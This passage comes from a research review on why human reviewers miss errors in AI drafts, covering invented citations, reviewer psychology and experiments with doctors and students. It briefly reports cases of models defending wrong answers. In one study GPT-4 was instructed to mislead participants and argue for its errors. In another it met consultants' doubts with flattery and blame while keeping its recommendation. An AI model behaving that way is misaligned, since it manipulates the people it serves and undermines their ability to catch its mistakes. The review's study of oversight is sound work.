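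The table gives their estimates for August 2025. Preprints are papers that researchers post before peer review.

| Archive | Invented, of all references | Number in the month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (preprints, mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (mainly social science and law preprints) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (journal articles) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

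The widely quoted total of 146,932 invented references added to the four archives in 2025 is partly a projection, based on the trend continuing to December.

Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many invented references in PubMed Central in a single month as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years, although Topaz's team searched only the open-access part. Zhao's estimate is about one reference in 370, while Topaz's rate for late 2025 is roughly one in 7,700 of those checked. Most of this twentyfold gap probably comes from invented references without identifiers, which Topaz's method couldn't detect, so the Topaz count is best treated as a minimum. Some of the gap may come from other changes since 2022 that made real titles harder to match. Still, the fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44), which supports Zhao's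 interpretation. Both audits show the steep rise beginning in mid-2024.

Two other researchers criticised the Topaz audit on different grounds in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, said the letter gave too little detail about its methods. Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University objected that it didn't distinguish references that support a paper's conclusions from incidental ones. He considers inaccurate or biased citations of real work the bigger problem, and thinks researchers are far from being able to detect them.

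### How the invented references got through

Papers with invented references usually contain only a few. Topaz told Retraction Watch that 91% of the affected papers had only one or two. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern on arXiv, where the share of papers with some, but no more than a tenth, of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. This makes spot checks unreliable. A referee who looks up five references out of 40 has a 12.5% chance of finding a single invented one, and about a 24% chance of finding at least one of two.

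The names on a reference may also reassure a reader. Zhao and colleagues found that real people named as authors on invented papers had on average 69% more publications than those named on comparable genuine references. Researchers who cited invented papers tended to have published less than their peers and to work alone or in small teams. They may have known the literature less well, and had fewer co-authors who might have noticed the invented references.

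Zhao and colleagues also had access to 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected, and estimated that the moderators let through about 79% of the invented references. The moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so this isn't a fair test of how well people detect false references when they try. Rejected manuscripts had 4.5 times the rate of invented references found in accepted ones, presumably because papers with invented references tend to have other faults that moderators look for.

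Journal review removed few of the remaining invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and estimated that 85% of the invented references remained. The estimate excludes preprints that journals rejected, so journals may stop more invented references than it suggests. Journals in the top tenth by impact had markedly lower rates, but impact made little difference among most other journals.

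Publishers have also been slow to correct the record. By the Topaz audit in February 2026, they had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, some of which dated from 2023, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were fake. Other papers had already cited some of the invented references, and some had appeared in systematic reviews that doctors use to guide treatment.

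Repeated citation makes an invented paper harder to detect. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so a search for an invented title can return a result. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if several papers had cited it consistently, so their method would miss an invented title that enough authors had copied. Ansari traced one of the NeurIPS citations to an earlier preprint whose authors had since corrected it. A model may have learned the false reference from that preprint, or a person may have copied it.

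### Government and consulting reports

Official reports usually have no opposing lawyer or journal referee to check them, and the evidence of false claims in them consists of scattered incidents. Ansari recounts that Deloitte Australia refunded 98,000 Australian dollars after invented citations were found in a report it wrote for the government. The US government's "Make America Healthy Again" report also contained invented citations, which were discovered only after publication. Retraction Watch found at least 14 fake references in a World Bank paper on obesity trends. In June 2026, Hale reported similar problems at another large consulting firm in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...*, and included a warning from GPTZero that such citations were becoming more common.

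We can't tell from these incidents whether consultants and officials make more or fewer errors than scientists. Nobody has audited a random sample of their reports the way Zhao and Topaz audited papers, and a well-known firm's mistake is more likely to make the news. All four incidents also came to light through invented references, which outsiders can look up. Outsiders may have no similar way to check a wrong spending figure or an unsupported conclusion about a welfare programme. Zhao and colleagues point out that policy memos and clinical notes have no equivalent of a citation index for their factual claims, and they expect errors there to be more common and harder to detect.

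## Theory: why a quick check misses a false claim

Many of the invented references in filings and journals survived because nobody looked them up. Someone had usually read the surrounding text, but reading rarely exposed the error. Psychologists have several explanations. A few come from experiments with AI text, while the better-established ones come from older research on trick questions, lie detection, baggage screening and cockpits, and may not fully apply to someone reviewing an AI draft.

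### Missing cues

When a person writes a memo, polish and accuracy tend to go together. A lawyer who gives the exact page of a key passage, for example, has probably looked at the decision. A hurried reader can therefore use detail, fluency and a consistent tone as rough signs of care. A language model produces page numbers and smooth sentences just as easily when the claim is false, so these signs are much weaker evidence that its drafts are accurate.

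Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, used software to identify probable AI assistance in 2.1 million preprints, and measured how complex the writing was from the length of its words and sentences. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI help, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. A referee who took complex prose as a sign of good research would have done worse than chance on the AI-assisted papers. But the study is observational, so researchers with weaker results may have been more likely to use AI. It also concerns the quality of whole papers, not the truth of single claims.

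The older evidence on fluency is mixed. In 1999, Reber and Schwarz found that people were slightly more likely to judge a statement true when its colour made it easy to read. A related 2007 study found that a hard-to-read font made people reason more carefully, but the effect disappeared when Meyer, Frederick and colleagues pooled a much larger set of experiments in 2015. So making AI drafts harder to read probably wouldn't make reviewers more careful.

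In 2025, *New sources of inaccuracy?* still described the persuasive power of a model's fluency and tone as speculative, but part of the idea has direct support. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 Americans a model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The overestimate is partly due to the choice of questions, which included many that the models were unsure of, so they got only 50% to 63% right. That choice doesn't explain the effect of length as easily, although the models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are now old.

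Some users do use the quality of an answer to judge whether it is true. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports a survey in which 58% of those who had come across hallucinations named poor content quality as the main sign. They could describe only the hallucinations they had noticed, and a well-written one would have lacked that sign.

### Plausibility

People can know the right answer and still not notice a wrong one. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that the Ark was Noah's. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* recounts the original experiments by Erickson and Mattson, who warned people in advance that some questions might be distorted. People still gave the expected answer to 52.3% of the distorted questions, even though they knew enough to spot the error. When the researchers moved the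 wrong name to the start of a sentence and asked whether the sentence was true, the error rate fell to 26.5%. The wrong name has to be similar to the right one for most people to overlook it. Moses, like Noah, is an Old Testament figure with a story about water, whereas few people overlook an unrelated name such as Nixon.

A language model chooses words that are likely in context, so its errors usually fit the surrounding text. An expert could therefore read past a mistake that they would correct at once if someone asked about it directly. This is an inference from Erickson and Mattson's experiments with trick questions, which long predate AI text.

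*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) gives more direct support because it tested people on AI answers. When the answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with 78.2% of the wrong ones and 67.2% of the right ones. They also spent less time on the wrong answers, about 53 seconds compared with 63 for the right ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, and they warn against generalising from the result. It probably does apply to false claims that match a common misconception, which reviewers may accept more readily and check more briefly than the truth.

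*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper about AI-written safety research, argues that training on human ratings may also make the remaining errors harder to spot. If raters penalise only the errors they notice, training does less to discourage the others.

Matsubara, Matsubara and Kotani (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing*, describe an error surrounded by sound material. They asked GPT-5 to write a short review from notes on placenta percreta, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The notes were mostly correct but included the unsafe idea that well-prepared secondary-level hospitals could now manage such cases. The model repeated this idea in a readable review with nine appropriate references. A referee who checked every reference would have found them all in order. The model failed to challenge a false premise in the prompt rather than inventing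 a claim, and one trial can't show how often this happens. Matsubara and colleagues also worry that better models will make fewer obvious errors but leave subtler ones that only a specialist would recognise.

### Belief by default

According to the psychologist Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people normally presume others are honest and start to doubt them only when something prompts it, such as a motive to lie or a contradiction. This is usually sensible because most of what people hear is honest. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, cite a 2019 study by Clare and Levine which found that people seldom consider whether a message is true unless prompted. They point out that people generally use a chatbot to get a task done, not to assess its accuracy. There is also no obvious motive to deceive behind an AI draft, so reviewers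 lack one common reason to doubt it.

Levine's theory is about honesty between people, so applying it to software is an inference. In a rival account, Chris Street argues that people have no fixed tendency to believe, and instead make an informed guess from the context when they have no better clue. The two accounts are hard to tell apart here because most claims in an AI draft are true, so the context favours belief anyway. Daniel Gilbert's experiments on belief under time pressure, covered in a later section, test the stronger idea that understanding a statement involves believing it.

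Brain recordings offer some direct evidence about what happens when a reader misses an AI error. Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, showed 27 people a picture for six seconds, followed by an AI-written description, one word at a time. Within about a fifth of a second, the false words people caught had produced a stronger brain response than the ones they missed. This fits the idea that a missed error never raises a doubt. The recordings can't show whether the weaker response caused the miss, since a lapse of attention could produce both. The task was also easier than reviewing a report, because people knew they were looking for mismatches, half the descriptions contained one, and they had just seen the picture they were checking against. They judged 84% of the descriptions correctly.

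Doubting a claim doesn't help much if the check that follows can't expose the error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in a way that didn't show. When they missed the hidden defects, they were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't reveal the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. Confirming that *Perconti* exists likewise couldn't reveal the error, which was in the description of the case.

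Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, verifying it and relying on it. Nearly all of the 18 studies in their review measured reliance, but only two examined doubt. Researchers therefore know far more about how often people accept wrong AI answers than about whether those people suspected the answers were wrong.

### Rarity

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images somewhat like those from airport baggage scanners. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did. WBUR (2011) reported the same effect in experts. Radiologists missed 12% of cancers in a batch of 100 cases, half of which were cancers, but 30% when the same cases came up in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare.

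Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much stronger evidence before reporting one, but they were about as good at telling targets from everything else as when targets were common. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the average effect may be exaggerated.

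Researchers disagree about the cause, and how far the finding applies to documents depends on it. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff let half of their 20 participants correct their previous answer. When one image in 50 contained a target, the miss rate was 31% without corrections and 10% with them. Many participants had seen the target but had already pressed the "absent" key out of habit. Reviewers don't read reports that fast, so this explanation would make rarity a smaller problem for documents.

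Boredom would carry over more easily to reviewing. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) regularly asked 60 people during a search whether their minds had wandered. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the rarity effect. A reviewer checking the thirtieth reference in a list that has been correct so far is probably in a similar state.

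Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect of rarity when people learned after every image whether they had been right. In some sorting tasks without feedback, the effect reverses, and people begin to count milder cases as targets when clear ones become scarce. Reviewers seldom learn soon afterwards which claims they misjudged, so rarity may affect them less than it affects people in the laboratory. As serious errors become rarer, reviewers might even start flagging trivial slips.

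None of these experiments used AI text, but they give some reason to expect that a more accurate model will make its reviewers less vigilant. In Fleck and Mitroff's study, without corrections, people missed 19% of targets when one image in ten contained one, and 31% when one in 50 did. Suppose one model makes 100 false claims in every 1,000 and a better one makes 20. If reviewers missed false claims at the same rates as in the study, they would let through 19 from the weaker model and about six from the better one. The better model would make a fifth as many errors, but about a third as many would get past reviewers, so its users would still be better off, but by less than its accuracy suggests.

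Slowing people down may not solve the problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, including forcing slower responses and having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but they also increased false alarms.

### Automation bias

People who work with a usually reliable machine tend to let its output replace their own search for evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of this research, much of it on cockpits and control rooms, found that operators overlook problems the machine doesn't report and follow its advice when it is wrong. Both experts and beginners made these errors, and the review concluded that training and instructions don't prevent them. Operators also monitored the machine itself poorly, mainly when other tasks competed for their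 attention.

An AI draft could have both effects. A reviewer may accept a wrong dose because it is in the draft, and may overlook the penicillin allergy because it isn't. The analogy is imperfect, since a cockpit alarm gives one recommendation at a time and a draft contains dozens of claims. The next section describes experiments with doctors and AI drafts, which are a closer match.

Neville Moray, who studied how operators monitor machines, objected that a missed fault doesn't prove complacency. Someone with several instruments to watch should look at a reliable one only occasionally, and will sometimes miss a fault even if they divide their attention as well as possible. Similarly, a hurried reviewer may miss false claims more from lack of time than from any bias.

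### Ten minutes for 40 claims

Suppose a reviewer has ten minutes for a report with 40 claims, one of them false, and needs three minutes to trace a claim to its source, rather than the five assumed earlier. The reviewer can trace three claims. If they choose them at random, the chance of finding the false one is 3 in 40, or 7.5%. Tracing all 40 claims would take two hours. Spreading the ten minutes evenly allows 15 seconds per claim, which is enough to read it but not to look anything up.

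Spot checks work better when a report contains many errors. If eight of the 40 claims are false, checking three at random has about a 50% chance of finding at least one false claim. Spot checks can therefore identify some very bad reports, but they rarely find the last error in a good one.

Choosing claims by risk also helps. Suppose the reviewer lists the ten riskiest details, such as unusual dates, figures and quotations, and the false claim has an 80% chance of being among them. A reviewer who checks three of these at random will find it 24% of the time, more than three times as often as with three checks across the whole report. The 80% is hypothetical, but the theory about rare facts gives some guidance on which details to pick.

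A run of clean checks is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a share *p* of a model's claims is false, the chance that ten random checks find nothing wrong is (1 − *p*)^10, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 26%. At 95% confidence, ten clean checks therefore rule out only error rates above about 26%, and three rule out only rates above 63%. Ruling out a rate above 2% takes 149 clean checks, or nearly seven and a half hours at three minutes each.

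Those limits apply to a model's output in general. Within a single report, the limit is only slightly lower, because each clean check leaves one fewer claim that could be false. After ten clean checks in a report of 40 claims, as many as nine of the other 30 could still be false at the same level of confidence.

### Telling claims apart and setting the bar

A reviewer who can't trace every claim has to decide which ones look doubtful. Signal detection theory, which Caruso and colleagues use for visual search, splits this decision into two parts. *Sensitivity* is how well the reviewer tells false claims from true ones. The *criterion* is how much doubt the reviewer needs before flagging a claim. Two reviewers with the same sensitivity can have very different miss rates if one flags anything slightly odd and the other flags only glaring mistakes.

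Missing cues and plausibility should mainly lower sensitivity, because they make true and false claims look alike. Rarity mainly raises the threshold for flagging a claim, as the search experiments show. Belief by default and automation bias probably raise it too, though they may also stop a reviewer from collecting the evidence needed to tell true claims from false ones.

An experiment with AI text shows how low sensitivity can be. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge GPT-5's answers to 15 reasoning questions. In seven of the answers, the researchers had planted an error in the conclusion and left the reasoning intact. The table gives the estimated share of answers that participants rejected.

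| Length of answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 29% |
| Medium | 54% | 19% |
| Long | 31% | 21% |

On short answers, people were no more likely to reject a wrong answer than a right one. They did best on answers of medium length, which complicates the idea that longer text is simply more persuasive. But each figure comes from only two or three questions on average, and no question was tested with answers of different lengths, so the differences may come from the questions. The planted errors were also unlike most hallucinations, because the reasoning before them pointed to the right conclusion. Even so, people missed about half of them or more at every length.

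Low sensitivity is a bigger problem when errors are rare, because most flags can then fall on true claims. Suppose a skim flags 30% of false claims and 10% of true ones, and one claim in 40 is false. Among 1,600 claims, the reviewer would flag 12 of the 40 false ones and 156 of the 1,560 true ones. The reviewer would miss 70% of the false claims, and only about one flag in 14 would be right.

A stricter reviewer catches more false claims but also flags more true ones. Under the usual bell-curve version of the theory, a reviewer with the same sensitivity who wanted to catch 80% of false claims would have to flag about 53% of the true ones, or 21 true claims in each report. A reviewer who flagged only 2% of true claims, to avoid wasting colleagues' time, would catch about 10% of the false ones. Reducing both kinds of error requires better evidence, such as the source itself.

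The skim still helps a reviewer decide which claims to trace. It flags about four claims per report, and tracing them finds the false claim 30% of the time, compared with about 10% for the same number of random checks. But the tracing takes nearly 13 minutes on average, which is more than the ten minutes available even without the time spent skimming.

The same skim would look much better in an experiment where half the claims were false. With the same sensitivity and threshold for flagging a claim, three in four flags would be correct.

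## Experiments with reviewers who were given flawed AI text

Experimenters who plant errors in AI text know which claims are false, so they can directly measure how often reviewers miss them, unlike researchers who study court filings or published papers. But the experiments are less realistic than everyday work, because no real patient or client depends on the outcome and errors are usually more common. None of the studies below tested the effect of giving people more or less time to check.

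### Doctors answering patients' messages

More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians with their inboxes, for example by drafting replies to patients' online portal messages. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check such drafts. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore and Washington area received 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft to edit and "send". Four of the drafts contained serious errors.

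Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft gave the wrong drug name because of a typo, and another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth offered generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. The first two errors are plainly false statements, but the last two are mainly missed emergencies, so the experiment tested more than the ability to spot hallucinated claims.

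In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed two thirds of the four flawed drafts on average. Only one corrected all four, and the other 19 each sent at least one flawed reply. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis, so about 13 must have missed each of the others. The physicians were therefore no better at catching a possible emergency in a child than at catching a typing mistake.

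Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each flawed draft without changing a word. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four per draft edited something else and left the error in. An edit is therefore weak evidence that a physician checked the draft for errors. Results from hospitals are more reassuring. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the AI drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. They evidently don't send most drafts blindly, but the drafts also tend to be longer than clinicians' own replies, so some of the edits may only have shortened them.

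After the task, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them and 75% considered them safe to use. Because only one physician had corrected every error, at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had just sent a flawed reply. They had no way of knowing this, and a doctor in a clinic wouldn't find out until something went wrong.

A sample of twenty is enough to show that many competent doctors miss errors like these, but it gives only a rough estimate of how many. The 75% miss rate for the ketoacidosis has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 53% to 89%. With only four errors, the average also depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose. All the physicians worked from drafts, so the results don't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing a reply from scratch.

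Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. They also mention automation bias, fatigue and the tendency to read a plausible answer as confirming one's own view, but the experiment didn't test any of these explanations. Serious errors were common in the experiment, appearing in four of the 18 drafts. If such errors are rarer in ordinary work, and rarity makes reviewers less careful, doctors might miss an even larger share of them there. But a doctor who knows the child may remember something that makes the stomach virus less likely.

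### Wrong suggestions about medical images

In an older experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, though the experiment used no language model or other AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review by Sánchez (2026) of research on AI and doctors' reasoning. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

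*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a similar experiment with brain scans. Nine readers looked at 20 scans with and without AI markings. Some of the markings labelled harmless features of a blood vessel as aneurysms. The table shows how wrong AI output affected readers at different levels of experience in the two experiments.

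| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion → wrong suggestion | Scans rated as normal: without AI → with a false AI marking |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% → 19.8% | 63.3% → 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% → 24.8% | 60.0% → 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% → 45.5% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but only the brain-scan experts were unaffected by the wrong output. Each figure for the scans comes from just 30 readings, so that result may be partly due to chance. The mammogram figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided reading, so part of the gap comes from the help that right suggestions gave. Sánchez adds that real screening products are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that the readings had no real consequences. The mammogram experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead even experts,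 but not how often this happens in a clinic.

Reviewers can also miss errors in advice they believe came from a person. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. A trusted colleague is less likely than an AI system to invent a legal case, but a lawyer might be just as willing to accept an invented case from either.

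AI that overlooks something can also mislead people. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the AI. They apparently took the absence of a prompt to mean there was nothing to find. The study was small and its cases included an unusually high share of AI errors, but a reviewer could similarly fail to notice that a discharge summary omits a penicillin allergy.

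### Explanations and training

Radiologists were harder to mislead in a larger experiment that used a language model's own errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without a model. The others received GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Participants could take as long as they liked.

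In the table, "matched" means a radiologist gave the same diagnosis as the model, or as the top diagnosis on the model's list. The ranges arise because agreement varied with whether the model's explanation was right or wrong.

| Format | Model's accuracy | Matched a right diagnosis | Matched a wrong diagnosis | Radiologists' gain over control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
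| List of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

When shown a single diagnosis, with or without an explanation, the radiologists matched fewer than a third of the wrong answers. Biro's physicians missed about twice that share of errors, possibly because they could approve a finished text, while the radiologists had to type their own diagnosis. Lists of five diagnoses were far more misleading than single ones. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth.

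A match doesn't prove that a radiologist followed the model, because they may have made the same mistake without help. Each format also had only four to seven wrong diagnoses, so one or two tempting cases could explain much of the difference. Step-by-step reasoning also made the model itself more accurate. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the reasoning no longer gave a significant advantage, though their adjusted analyses of the full set still favoured it.

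Flawed explanations did little to stop radiologists from accepting a correct diagnosis. In the step-by-step group, radiologists gave the model's correct diagnosis 94% of the time when its reasoning contained an error and 91% of the time when it didn't. This was harmless in the experiment, which scored only the diagnosis, but in a legal memo the reasoning matters too. A partner who agrees with the memo's conclusion may let through an invented case that supports it.

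Teaching doctors about AI doesn't reliably protect them either. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six written cases and could choose to consult a language model's suggestions. For one group, the researchers put serious errors into the suggestions for half of the cases. That group reasoned less accurately than the group given unaltered suggestions. No untrained doctors took part, so the course may have reduced the errors' effect without preventing it.

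### Students, customers and consultants

Non-experts have to judge AI text on a wider range of subjects. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded how 77 people worked with a version of GPT-4 instructed to mislead them. The participants came from two universities and were 22 years old on average. They ranked 15 items by usefulness for surviving on the Moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word science article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen.

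The researchers planted 11 errors in the material for the summary and 20 in the travel advice. One error said that sneezing flushes out "cells" instead of "particulates", and others gave wrong ticket prices or put attractions in the wrong city. For these two tasks, the researchers measured over-reliance as the share of planted errors that ended up in a participant's work. For the ranking task, they compared each person's results with and without the model. Participants had 15 minutes per task.

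Software then grouped similar stretches of clicking, scrolling and typing, and the researchers looked for groups that were associated with unusually high or low over-reliance. While planning the trip, over-reliant participants pasted text five or six times a minute, often a whole paragraph. More careful participants pasted one to three times and sometimes edited what they pasted. They also tended to read the assignment closely before they began, and several recalled having an outline or their own ideas before they used the model's answers.

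The same contrast appeared in the other tasks. When ranking the survival items, careful participants read the model's answer and then did the ranking themselves, while over-reliant ones kept switching back to the model. In the summaries, careful participants corrected individual words and phrases, while over-reliant ones skimmed the page and pasted large blocks. After "a rough review", one over-reliant participant described the summary as "basically consistent with the article".

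Nine people in the ranking task hesitated, questioned the model and then accepted its answer. One discussed the disagreement with the model and reported that "it convinced me". This happened partly because the experiment instructed the model to defend its errors. But these participants had sensed that something was wrong, and they raised their doubts with the model that had made the error. On the trip-planning task, they could have used the search engine open beside the chat.

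These habits are associated with over-reliance, but they don't necessarily cause it. Liu and colleagues point out that the deadline, low motivation or unfamiliarity with the subject could cause both the pasting and the missed errors. A professional may also have good reason to paste a long passage and check it afterwards. The tasks carried little risk, and the students had less at stake than a doctor or lawyer signing a document.

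Customers who use an organisation's own chatbot have even less reason to expect errors, but there is little direct evidence about them. Blanchard and colleagues found that most of the relevant studies cover related tasks, such as product searches and quizzes. In one study, members of the public used leading language models to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios. They did no better than people who used their ordinary sources, and worse than the models alone. Participants in a shopping experiment enjoyed searching more with a language model, even when it led them to less accurate decisions, so customer satisfaction is a poor sign that a chatbot's answers are correct. In the Air Canada case, the customer relied on the chatbot, although another page of the airline's website had the right information.

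Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers analysed all 4,339 prompts. When consultants questioned a recommendation, the model typically produced more statistics to support it. Its replies to further challenges contained apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but the recommendation stayed the same. One reply included an apology for the confusion and blamed the consultant for not providing any financial data.

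The education researcher Stephen Downes objects that the study used a model from 2023 and that its business problem may not have had a correct answer. A model that defends a reasonable recommendation isn't necessarily misleading anyone. Walsh also doesn't say how many consultants accepted a wrong answer after challenging it. The study is better evidence of how GPT-4 responded to doubt than of how often consultants gave in.

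### What people report about their own checking

Surveys give a more favourable picture than most of these experiments. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists at a Romanian hospital about their use of AI. Fifty-six used it at least once a week for clinical documents, mostly referral letters and discharge summaries. On average, these users estimated that they checked 70% of the output line by line before putting it into a patient's record.

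If the unchecked 30% were as likely to contain errors as the rest, 30% of the errors would reach the records even if every check were perfect. Among the users, 64% had noticed at least one error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment or safety, a figure that excludes any errors they missed.

Users who trusted AI more checked less of its output, though the correlation was modest (−0.31). Trust may make people less careful, but people who check often may also find more errors and lose trust as a result. Fewer than half of the invited staff responded, and careful staff may have been more willing to describe their habits.

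*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* reports an online survey of 192 participants, mostly German and Swiss. Of these, 38% said they always verified a model's output, 51% said they did so selectively, and 11% said they never did. Some who said they verified everything also admitted to accepting AI summaries uncritically. They may not have thought that summaries needed verification, although a summary can contradict its source as easily as any other text.

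The wording of a survey can change the result a lot. The same paper cites a global study in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and another in which only 27% of Germans regularly verified it. Respondents may also differ on what counts as checking. The paper's definition includes comparing an answer with what one already knows, which is quicker than looking up a source but would not expose a plausible invented citation.

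None of these surveys compared people's answers with their behaviour. Biro's experiment comes closest, because physicians who had just sent flawed replies judged the drafts to be safe. Workplace incentives may explain some of the gap between intending to check and checking. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports on a March 2026 paper which found that service workers skipped validation mainly because nobody paid attention to the errors. Dratsch similarly suggested to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that people who feel accountable for their decisions may be less prone to automation bias.

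### When review and AI advice help

Human review can remove most of the serious errors in some kinds of text. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is a reduction of almost nine tenths, whereas Biro's physicians caught one third of the errors.

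Speech-recognition errors are probably easier to find than a language model's. A misheard word often makes a sentence odd, and a clinician who reviews their own dictation knows what they meant to say. A reviewer has neither advantage when checking a fluent false claim about a study they haven't read. The result therefore shows that review can work well when the reviewer has something reliable to compare the text with, but not that it works as well on every AI draft.

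Newer note-writing tools record a consultation and have a language model summarise it, which reintroduces errors that are harder to catch. O'Kane and colleagues cite estimates that 1.47% of the sentences in such notes contain hallucinations, and that 44% of those could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Omissions affected an estimated 3.45% of sentences in the transcripts, and are especially easy to miss because the reviewer has to remember what was left out. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

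AI advice can also make people more accurate if it is usually right. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. In a colonoscopy trial, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. These systems mark a spot on an image, which the doctor can inspect at once. Sánchez suggests this is why they help more than a written diagnosis, which takes nearly as much reasoning to check as to produce.

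A trial of written advice supports that idea, although it didn't test it. Fifty physicians worked on complex cases, and their median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians who had access to it evidently didn't benefit from much of what it got right. A reviewer who becomes suspicious of everything a model writes could therefore lose accuracy too.

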